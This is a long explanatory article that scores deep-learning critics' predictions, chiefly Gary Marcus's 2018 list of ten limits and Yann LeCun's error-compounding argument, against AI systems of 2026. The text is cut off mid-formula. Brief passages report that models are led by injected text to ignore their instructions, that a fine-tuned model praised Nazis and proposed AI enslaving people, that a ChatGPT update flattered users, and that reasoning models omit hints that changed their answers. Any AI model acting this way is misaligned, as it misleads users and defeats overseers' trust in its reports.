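# Deep-learning skeptics' concrete predictions since 2018, scored against the AI systems of 2026

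## Who made the predictions and how they can be scored

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It became the dominant approach to artificial intelligence after 2012, when a deep network set a record at recognizing objects in photographs. Nearly every well-known AI product now uses it, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and programs that generate images from descriptions. Deep learning has had critics throughout, and from about 2018 several of them began to name particular things that neural networks could not do, or would not do by a given year. They made these predictions in lists, tests, bets and published prompts that a model had answered foolishly. As of December 2026, most of the predictions can be checked against working systems.

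### The critics and what they think is missing

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. His complaint goes back to a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers for training. The networks learned to copy those and some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. A person sees the rule at once. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) argued that the far larger networks of the day still failed on cases outside the range of their training examples. He listed ten limits, many of which he traced to this weakness. He proposes combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses the explicit variables, rules and logic of ordinary software. Researchers call such systems neurosymbolic.

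Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with Marcus. He thinks deep-learning systems lack common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that nobody bothers to write down.

Yann LeCun is a different sort of critic because he helped to invent deep learning. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for that work (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He criticizes large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, because he thinks they lack a world model: a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. A machine with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different actions before it acts. In April 2026, LeCun told an audience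 at Brown University that without one, today's systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Seoul that October, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable (ifeng, *The Next Generation of AI Must Understand the Real World*, 2026, in Chinese).

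François Chollet also works in the field. He wrote Keras, a popular library for neural networks, spent ten years at Google and then founded a laboratory called Ndea, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans*. He distinguishes memorized skill from the ability to solve a new kind of problem from a few examples, and he built a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure that ability. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, proposed that the missing piece is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves the task.

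Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University studies automated planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check their own plans "by themselves". They accepted using the models to propose plans if a separate, reliable program checked them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who began graduate work in AI in 1976, is more interested in how slowly technologies get built and adopted than in what component AI might be missing. On January 1, 2018, he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thinks they have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

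These six skeptics disagree among themselves. LeCun and Chollet object to particular architectures and training methods, but they expect neural networks to be part of the answer. Marcus expects this too, but he and LeCun have argued publicly since at least 2018 about what to add. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Marcus wrote in 2018 that learning from video, which LeCun was already recommending, would not by itself solve the problems Marcus had listed. A purely neural system that learned physics from video and reasoned well about it would therefore vindicate LeCun and count against Marcus. A language model that succeeds by relying on a logic program does roughly the reverse.

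### What the critics tested, and what exists now

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with adjustable connections between them. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The systems Marcus wrote about in 2018 mostly did one job each. The image classifier that started the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and learned from about a million photographs to sort pictures into roughly a thousand categories. Other networks turned the pixels of an Atari game into joystick movements, or highlighted the words in a passage that answered a question.

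Language models changed that. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which critics tested in 2020, is autoregressive, meaning it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Because almost any task can be written as text to continue, one network could attempt thousands of tasks, though often badly. By 2022 companies were training their models further to follow instructions, and the public could use image generators that worked from written descriptions. Many of the best-known failures came from these systems, which generally answered immediately, without writing out intermediate steps and with no way to check their answers.

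Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do the scratch work before answering. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them, DeepSeek's R1, was trained. The model receives a problem, writes a long run of intermediate tokens and ends with a clearly marked answer. A program called a verifier checks whether the answer is correct. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make runs that end in correct answers more likely. Over many problems, this moves some of the checking into the model.

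The verifier in this procedure checks only the answer, a point Kambhampati and colleagues emphasize. In one experiment, they trained a model on mazes, each paired with a record of a search for the way out. When they paired each maze with the record from a different maze instead, the model found correct paths about as often as before, or more often. The experiment used models built for the purpose, so it does not settle how the largest commercial models work. It is still a good reason to score a prediction by whether the answer is right, however thoughtful the text before it looks.

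The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates symbolic verifiers, such as compilers, software tests and proof checkers, from learned ones, which are neural networks trained to grade. A learned verifier is harder to trust because it can make mistakes of its own, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules to every step. This is one reason progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where symbolic verifiers are easy to get.

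The last change is tool use. A model of 2026 can write and run a program and use the result, search the web, or submit a proof to a checker and repair whatever the checker rejects. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the result was verified by the communities that maintain Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

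### Five forms of prediction

The predictions come in five forms, and each can go wrong in its own way.

Most items on Marcus's 2018 list claim that a whole class of system cannot do a whole class of thing. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so a strict reader could say that they only describe the networks of 2018. But Marcus also predicted that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a system cannot do something. Testing a complaint about reliability, such as the one that a network's answers often cannot be trusted, requires an error rate over many cases. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for Nautilus, Marcus granted that nobody had formally proved any limits on deep learning, and based the case on observed failures.

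An argument from theory tries to derive a system's failure from how the system works. Kambhampati and colleagues offered one in 2024. They argued that a language model spends the same amount of computing on each token, however hard the question, while some questions in logic have no upper bound on the time needed to answer them, so a model that replies immediately cannot be reasoning its way to the answer. Someone who disagrees can dispute a premise or the step to the conclusion. A system that does the supposedly impossible task shows that the argument is wrong, but not which part of it is wrong.

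The weak point seems to be the step from fixed computing per token to fixed computing per answer. Each token of a reasoning model still takes about the same amount of computing, but the model can write ten tokens or ten thousand before it answers, so the total can grow with the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that step-by-step training changes the original question. They later reported that a model trained on hard mazes often wrote enormously long traces for a trivial maze with no walls. This is evidence that length is a poor guide to effort, but it doesn't restore the claim that the computing is fixed.

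Some predictions rest on an example prompt, a single question or instruction that a model gets wrong. Anyone can rerun it, but it is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, whether the model fails or succeeds. Models generate their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one run and work on the next. Once a prompt becomes famous, it and its answer also spread across the web and into the next model's training data, a problem called contamination. Success therefore counts against this kind of prediction only if the model succeeds on repeated runs and on new variants that test the same ability.

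A scored test uses many prompts instead of one. *ARC Prize 2025: Technical Report* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and that the best entry solved 24% of a hidden set. Hiding the questions guards against contamination. A score counts against the prediction if it reaches a threshold the critic set in advance and the system kept to the test's conditions. In that competition, entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which excluded the large commercial models, so the 24% doesn't measure what the best AI in the world could do.

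The fifth form is the dated forecast or wager. Brooks uses a clear notation for his forecasts. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, so the forecast is wrong only if the event happens sooner. "BY 2030" means the event will have happened by then, so the forecast is wrong only if the date passes without it. "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. A wager adds written terms, a stake and usually a judge, which makes it the easiest kind of prediction to settle, though a judge can only apply the terms as written. Some of Brooks's forecasts are less precise. In one of the newer ones, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he gives no way to measure this.

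### The three verdicts

Each prediction gets one of three verdicts.

- *Met*: a documented system does what the critic said it could not do, under the conditions that the critic's wording sets.
- *Narrowed*: systems now handle the original examples, but they fail on harder cases of the same kind, or succeed only with help that the wording excludes.
- *Still standing*: systems fail the test as worded, or nobody has made a qualifying attempt. The text says which.

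"Met" describes the challenge, so a prediction of failure that has been met is one that the critic got wrong.

For example, Davis and Marcus published some questions in 2015 that people answer without any training. One asks whether a pin pushed into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. Another asks whether a polyester shirt would do for making a salad. Marcus repeated them in 2018 and added that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. The right verdict then was "still standing", because nobody had made an attempt. Today's language models answer both questions correctly without tools, so the verdict is now "met". The questions have been in print for over a decade, so a model could have memorized the answers. If it got the carrot right but failed the same question about a fork and a baked potato, the verdict would drop to "narrowed",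 but models answer that correctly too. Two questions cannot settle the much larger claim that models have common sense in general.

Whether an AI's success refutes a prediction can depend on how much help the prediction's wording allows. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, pointed out that an exceptional mathematician had guided the AI for months, and that the pair relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already written for it. The proof would refute a prediction that AI would play no serious part in proving the hypothesis, but not a prediction that no AI would prove it without human guidance. The same issue arises with tools. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count a language model that runs code as a neurosymbolic system, and on that reading such a model's successes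 do not refute a claim about neural networks alone. It is fair to hold critics to what they wrote. If the claim was about language models "by themselves", a checker that filters the answers is outside help. A verifier used only in training is a harder case, but the finished model does work by itself, so it gets the credit here unless the critic ruled out such training.

A prediction can still stand because AI systems have tried the task and failed, or because no one has tried it, and the two should be distinguished because they are evidence of different things. Among the challenges that Marcus proposed in 2018 was a robot that could put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions, without vast amounts of trial and error. A good robot's failure at this would support the prediction, but if no one has tried it on those terms, the prediction is untested, and the gap may only reflect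 what laboratories choose to spend money on. When a company would profit a lot from showing that its machine can do something and never shows it, that is weak evidence that the machine can't. Old failures also need retesting. GPT-4 failed a planning test in 2023, but the systems of 2026 haven't had a qualifying attempt until someone runs that test on a current model, with whatever tools the wording allows.

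## The 2018 list of ten limits, item by item

Marcus set no deadline for any of the ten items. Most of the testable sentences contain "at present", "currently" or "as yet", words that limit them to January 2018, as "thus far" does in the headings. Later systems can only make these descriptions outdated, and the verdicts here score how outdated they are.

One passage does make a prediction. LeCun had recommended learning from video, a form of unsupervised learning, in which a network trains on raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting what comes next. Marcus expected this approach to leave "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables", and saw no progress in it towards open-ended inference, interpretability or ease of debugging. Five months later OpenAI released the first GPT model, which had learned in roughly this way from unlabelled books, so the forecast has been tested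 very thoroughly. It was wrong about inference but has held up much better on the other points.

### Need for data

Marcus's example was the invented word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can say whether any of their friends has a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition" and worked best with thousands to billions of examples.

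Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 could usually write a sentence using a made-up word after being given its definition, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast. This ability is called in-context learning. The network's weights don't change, but the definition is part of the input, and the model conditions its next words on it. Current models can handle "schmister" and also kinship terms that a user makes up on the spot.

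Models do less well on harder material. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a New Guinea language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar book and a word list in its prompt. Its translations were about as good as those of a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2025) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. Marcus had asked about learning from stated rules, and the models tested got little from the book's stated rules of grammar.

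Language models also use far more total training data than children do. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples…*, calculated that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times as much text as GPT-3.

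Networks may not *need* this much text. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, limits training data to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. Its organizers reported in 2023 that on the contest's own tests, which emphasize grammar, the best small models beat some models trained on trillions of words. But nobody has used so little text to train a model that can program or do physics. The verdict is *narrowed* because models can learn a new concept from one definition, but only after training on far more text than any person could read.

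### Transfer

Marcus's second item is that networks can fail when a familiar task changes slightly. He cited a network that had mastered the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. The network failed when researchers at Vicarious moved the paddle up a little or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. He also cited a reading comprehension test in which Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, such as a line about a fictional quarterback in a different bowl game. The average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that the patterns such networks learn are "more superficial than they initially appear".

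Researchers have kept running versions of the distractor test. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Reasoning models are much harder to distract, but it can still be done. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) found that irrelevant additions, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, made wrong answers to mathematics problems about three times as likely. Because the starting error rate was low, that is a loss of a few points, compared with 39 for the models of 2017. *Narrowed* therefore seems the right score for this limit.

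Marcus now raises the transfer question at a larger scale. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, he objected that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate (Marcus 2026, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI's giant math drop*). He argued that without these, no one could tell a real step towards general intelligence from a clever use of Lean that would not carry over to other fields. After the Riemann proof, he compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which "didn't generalize to all that much else". The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about contracts.

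### Hierarchical structure

Sentences can have clauses nested inside them. In Marcus's example, a teenager "who previously crossed the Atlantic" set a record for a flight around the world. The subject of "set" is the teenager, although "the Atlantic" comes right before the verb. Marcus argued that networks treat a sentence as a flat sequence of words and so must rely on "proxies that are ultimately inadequate", such as a word's position.

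The evidence was a set of experiments that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in final form as *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands in a tiny language, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and modifiers such as "around left" and "after" build longer commands. They trained recurrent networks, the standard language architecture of the time, and varied what they held back:

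- With a random fifth of the commands held back, the best network got over 99% of them right.
- With only short action sequences in training and longer ones in the test, the best network got about 21%.
- With "jump" shown only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every combination, the best network got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice".

The last result is the damaging one. A child who knows "walk twice" and "jump" knows "jump twice".

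Two later results greatly weakened it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave a language model 14 worked examples of breaking a long command into short ones and solving them piece by piece. The model then got over 99% of SCAN's long commands right, against 16% when the prompt merely showed reasoning steps, though it helped a good deal that the researchers had supplied the method of decomposition. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni themselves (2023) trained a small standard network on a long series of miniature languages. The words meant something different in each language, so the network had to learn how to combine meanings rather than memorize them. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%. On new puzzles with nonsense words, it gave the correct answer about as often as people did, at roughly 80%,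 while GPT-4 failed between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on the format. The network still got everything wrong on the test with longer sequences.

So the obstacle was the training, not neural networks as such. Hewitt and Manning (2019) also looked inside BERT, a Google language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. They searched for a single matrix *B* that would make ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² approximate the number of steps between any two words *i* and *j* in the sentence's grammatical tree, where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the words' vectors. The matrix they found recovers much of the tree, although nobody had built trees into the network.

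*Large Linguistic Models* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, 2025) contains the most direct modern test. The researchers wrote new sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, such as "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", and asked models to draw the syntax tree and add another level of nesting. OpenAI's o1 did both, and performed much better than the models without step-by-step reasoning. For language, this item is *met*. Marcus also expected trouble with hierarchy in planning and motor control, where the evidence is different and less favourable.

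### Open-ended inference

In 2018 the best reading systems could find answers that a passage stated outright, but Marcus knew of none that could infer what a passage left unsaid with "anything like human-level accuracy". One of his examples was working out a character's intentions from indirect dialogue. Inference also depends on sentence structure, since a reader who cannot tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom.

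*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on almost exactly this. GPT-4 matched or outperformed the people on hints, false beliefs and misdirection. It did worse at recognizing when a speaker had accidentally said something tactless, which the researchers attributed to its tendency not to commit to an answer unless the story strictly proved it.

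Models did worse on long documents. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested them by hiding a sentence in a document and asking a question that shared no key words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o got 99% right with short documents but 70% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models lost more than half of their accuracy. The models failed more at finding the relevant sentence than at drawing the inference. Marcus's wording set no length, so the item is *met*.

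### Transparency

Marcus's examples for the fifth item were medical diagnosis and financial trading, where users might want to know "how a given system made a given decision". A programmer can read a variable called "last_character_typed", but the developer of a network sees only that some unit in some layer has some value.

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing labels. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first built a substitute for parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute gives nearly the same outputs, but its units, called features, are active rarely enough that a person can often tell what each responds to. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others for a particular prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which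 combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers checked the tracing by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

That is a real explanation of an answer, supported by an experiment, but it falls far short of what a doctor would need. The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards narrower, practical uses.

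An easier option is to ask the model how it reached its answer, or to read the steps it writes before answering, but either account can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another computing its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints at the answer to questions. When a hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

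The transparency item is *still standing*. Researchers have so far achieved the transparency Marcus asked for with some answers, but not with models in general.

### Prior knowledge

Marcus wrote that deep-learning researchers preferred to have networks learn everything from the data set, even where people already knew the answer. For example, a network that learned from images whether a tower of blocks would fall had no access to Newton's laws. He also wrote that "no training set will tell us" what to do about a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle, or whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience.

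The training set turned out to be most of the public internet, which covers both. Models give sensible advice about the rope, and a user can also give them a repair manual. The Riemann proof relied on a library of formalized mathematics, which is about as explicit as prior knowledge gets. Marcus sees that reliance as a reason for caution, because hundreds if not thousands of people spent years building the library and medicine has nothing comparable. He may be right about medicine, but in the proof a network used a large body of human knowledge in symbolic form, which the 2018 paper had said was missing.

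The problem Marcus illustrated with block towers remains. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them very well, then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. The forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. The network, trained only on trajectories, had learned to extend them without learning the law behind them. This is a reason to give networks prior knowledge, and current models can take in such knowledge from text and tools. Judged by its heading and Marcus's two practical questions, the item is *met*.

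### Causation and correlation

Height and vocabulary are correlated in children because both increase with age. Marcus wrote that a network could easily learn the correlation but had "no inherent representation of causality" from which to infer that making a child taller would not improve its vocabulary.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had made a related argument a few months earlier. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) summarizes it as the claim that human-level AI cannot emerge from learning machines that ignore causal relationships. Pearl's notation makes the difficulty exact. Write *V* for vocabulary, *H* for height and *A* for age. What a network learns from records of children is P(*V* | *H*), the distribution of vocabulary among children of a given height. The effect of changing height is a different quantity:

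P(*V* | do(*H* = *h*)) = Σₐ P(*V* | *H* = *h*, *A* = *a*) P(*A* = *a*)

If vocabulary depends only on age, *H* drops out of the right-hand side and the expression reduces to P(*V*), so changing height doesn't affect vocabulary. But the formula holds only if age is a common cause of the other two. The records alone don't establish this, because a different causal structure could produce the same records.

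Language models partly escape the argument because their training text includes the results of experiments and explanations of what causes what. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It got 97% right, well ahead of statistical methods that work from measurements of the variables, but it had memorized part of the test. Zečević and colleagues (2023) argued that such models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal facts they have read.

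Models did worse on tests where recall doesn't help. *CLadder*, by Jin and colleagues (2023), has 10,000 yes-or-no questions that state probabilities and a causal structure, some with nonsense words for variables. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4 got 62%, or 70% when its prompt laid out the steps of Pearl's method. On another of their tests, which lists correlations and asks what causal conclusions follow, 17 models did little better than chance. These results are from 2023 models and are very weak evidence about current ones. A model that can run code can also run the standard algorithms that solve both kinds of problem.

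In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models about situations with two independent causes of one effect. The question was how likely each part was, given the others. GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude were often closer to the correct probabilities than the human participants, who tended to treat things as going together when they did not. The models still fell short on explaining away, where learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. On this evidence, people are not reliably better than the models at distinguishing causation from correlation.

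This item is *narrowed*. Any current chatbot handles Marcus's example easily, but it is harder to score whether a network *inherently* distinguishes causation from correlation, because so much of its success comes from causal knowledge that people wrote down.

### A stable world

The eighth item, the only one without "thus far" in its heading, is a mild prediction that deep learning should work best where the rules never change, as in Go, and "less well in systems such as politics and economics that are constantly changing". The example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches and badly missed the peak of the 2013 season. This is an odd choice because Google Flu Trends used a simple statistical regression, not a neural network.

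Forecasting contests are a better test because their questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the training data. The Forecasting Research Institute scores models on such questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.081. The institute extrapolated that models would match the experts around November 2026, with wide error bars. A model's parameters still stay fixed after training, and it needs a web search to report last week's news. Search and frequent retraining make up for much of this limitation, so this item counts as *narrowed*.

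### Trust and engineering

Marcus's ninth item is that deep learning works as an approximation but its answers "often cannot be fully trusted". He listed cases in which networks misidentified striped patterns as school buses, a parking sign with stickers on it as a refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. He noted that four years after researchers first described such cases, "no robust solution has been found".

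No reliable defence against manipulated inputs has been found since 2018. On a standard set of small photographs, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that kept a record 74% accuracy when an attacker could alter every pixel slightly. They estimated that people would manage about 90%. Hidden or cleverly worded text can similarly make a language model ignore its instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

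Ordinary errors have become rarer. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most had disappeared or shrunk within 15 months of publication, and the rate of invented citations was at or near zero for the best models. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) nevertheless puts making things up first among the faults that machines have and people mostly don't. Deliberate attacks, which succeed against every kind of current system, are stronger evidence than ordinary errors for rating this limit *still standing*.

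The tenth item follows from the others. Marcus wrote that it is easy to build something that works in limited circumstances but "quite difficult to guarantee" that it will work in new ones. He cited Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft design, in which engineers combine parts that each come with sound guarantees.

Companies have built products for hundreds of millions of people on neural networks, so it is possible to engineer with deep learning, but they still can't guarantee how the networks will behave. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after further training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, wrote insecure code as intended but also sometimes praised Nazis and recommended that AI should enslave people. Changing one function in conventional software doesn't affect the rest of the program in this way. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update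 that had looked good in tests, then withdrew it within days because it made ChatGPT flatter its users. This item is also *still standing*. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites studies in which companies saw little financial return as evidence of unreliability, but this evidence is poor because returns also depend on prices and on how well a company uses the product.

### The school-science test

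The paper closes with four "bolder challenges": answering open-ended questions about any video or text, learning school science, playing many games and applying what was learned in one to others, and assembling tents or shelves with a robot. Only the science challenge came with an existing test and a score to beat. The Allen Institute for AI had run a contest on multiple-choice questions for American eighth-graders, who are about 13. The best of several hundred entries got 59%. Marcus thought that web searches could answer many such questions but that others needed inference and general knowledge.

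Systems soon overcame it. In 2019 the institute's own system, Aristo, which used BERT-style language models, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's eighth-grade Regents science exam. By 2024 general-purpose models such as GPT-4o scored about 94% on a separate test of diagrams from school science books.

Marcus also cited an article in which Ernest Davis argued that exams are the wrong test, because they leave out what every child knows. Davis suggested asking, for example, when Sally's favourite cow will be alive again if it died yesterday. Current models answer correctly that it won't be, so the challenge is *met*.

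### Replies and later reviews

The replies in 2018 came within days. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called Marcus's article disappointing and, according to Synced, objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and writes it out in another language, and Dietterich said that this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He added, in a tweet reproduced in TNW's *That's not how any of this works*, that Marcus barely addressed such accomplishments. LeCun agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples.

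LeCun's charge was unfair to Marcus's paper, which discusses unsupervised learning by name, but it identified the right weakness. Marcus had treated classification with labelled data as the typical case, and the systems that overcame several of the limits he listed learned mainly by predicting unlabelled text.

Marcus's published report cards cover a later essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), which repeats several of the 2018 complaints. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he marked nearly every claim "still true" or still open, including the claim that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language. He would only have softened the 2022 title slightly. A year later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might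 work, but still found the essay "bang on" in most other respects. He also counted DeepSeek's R1 as a success for neurosymbolic AI, because fixed rules checked some of its answers during training. That is generous to the prediction, since the network did the reasoning.

| Item | Verdict | Marcus's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Need for data | Narrowed | Not in his report cards |
| Transfer | Narrowed | Doubts that success in mathematics will carry over (2026) |
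| Hierarchical structure | Met | Not in his report cards |
| Open-ended inference | Met | Disagrees: no genuine understanding (2024), reasoning errors persist (2025) |
| Transparency | Still standing | Not in his report cards |
| Prior knowledge | Met | Credits special-purpose symbolic tools and libraries (2026) |
| Causation and correlation | Narrowed | Not in his report cards |
| Stable world | Narrowed | Not in his report cards |
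| Trustworthiness | Still standing | Agrees (2026) |
| Difficulty of engineering | Still standing | Agrees that reliability is lacking (2026) |
| School-science challenge | Met | Not in his report cards |

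## LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate in autoregressive models

Marcus built the 2018 list from failures that researchers had already seen. In 2023 LeCun instead offered a one-line calculation meant to show that autoregressive models must go wrong in long answers, however good they are at short ones. *Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on LeCun's keynote that July, records his conclusion that nobody can fix such models to make them factual.

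### The formula and its assumptions

Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer out of what LeCun called the tree of "correct" answers, in posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. An answer of *n* tokens is correct only if none of its tokens does this, so

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

This shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. To find the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct, set the expression equal to ½ and take logarithms:

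*n* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69/*e*

The approximation works because −ln(1 − *e*) is very close to *e* when *e* is small. If each token has a 1% chance of going wrong, the half-length is about 69 tokens, or three or four sentences. At 0.1%, it is about 690 tokens. At the 1% rate, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of being correct. LeCun accepted that training could reduce *e*, but thought that eliminating the problem would require models that were not autoregressive.

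Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions in the formula: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model can never correct an error. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), but the formula's exponential decline does not require it. If *e*ₜ is the chance that token *t* is wrong when all the tokens before it were right, the chance of no error in *n* tokens is exactly (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. This product shrinks exponentially as long as *e*ₜ never drops below some fixed floor above zero.

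Dropping the first two assumptions can slow the decline a lot, though. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, while the rest became more predictable as the text went on. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 hard tokens, and only those can go wrong, each with a 1% chance, the whole answer is correct about 60% of the time.

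The argument depends on the third assumption, which is partly hidden in the definition of *e*. Under a literal reading, a token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no continuation could still lead to a correct one. A wrong sum that the model later corrects therefore doesn't count. Perhaps 1% of a model's tokens are mistakes, but *e* is only the share that are fatal, which could be far smaller. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same kind of decline, makes the assumption explicit by measuring the distance between the model's output and the right one so that later tokens can never undo an earlier error.

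### An answer that can recover

Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an answer that is on track derails with probability *e*, and one that is off track recovers with probability *r*. If *a*ₜ is the probability of being on track after *t* steps, then

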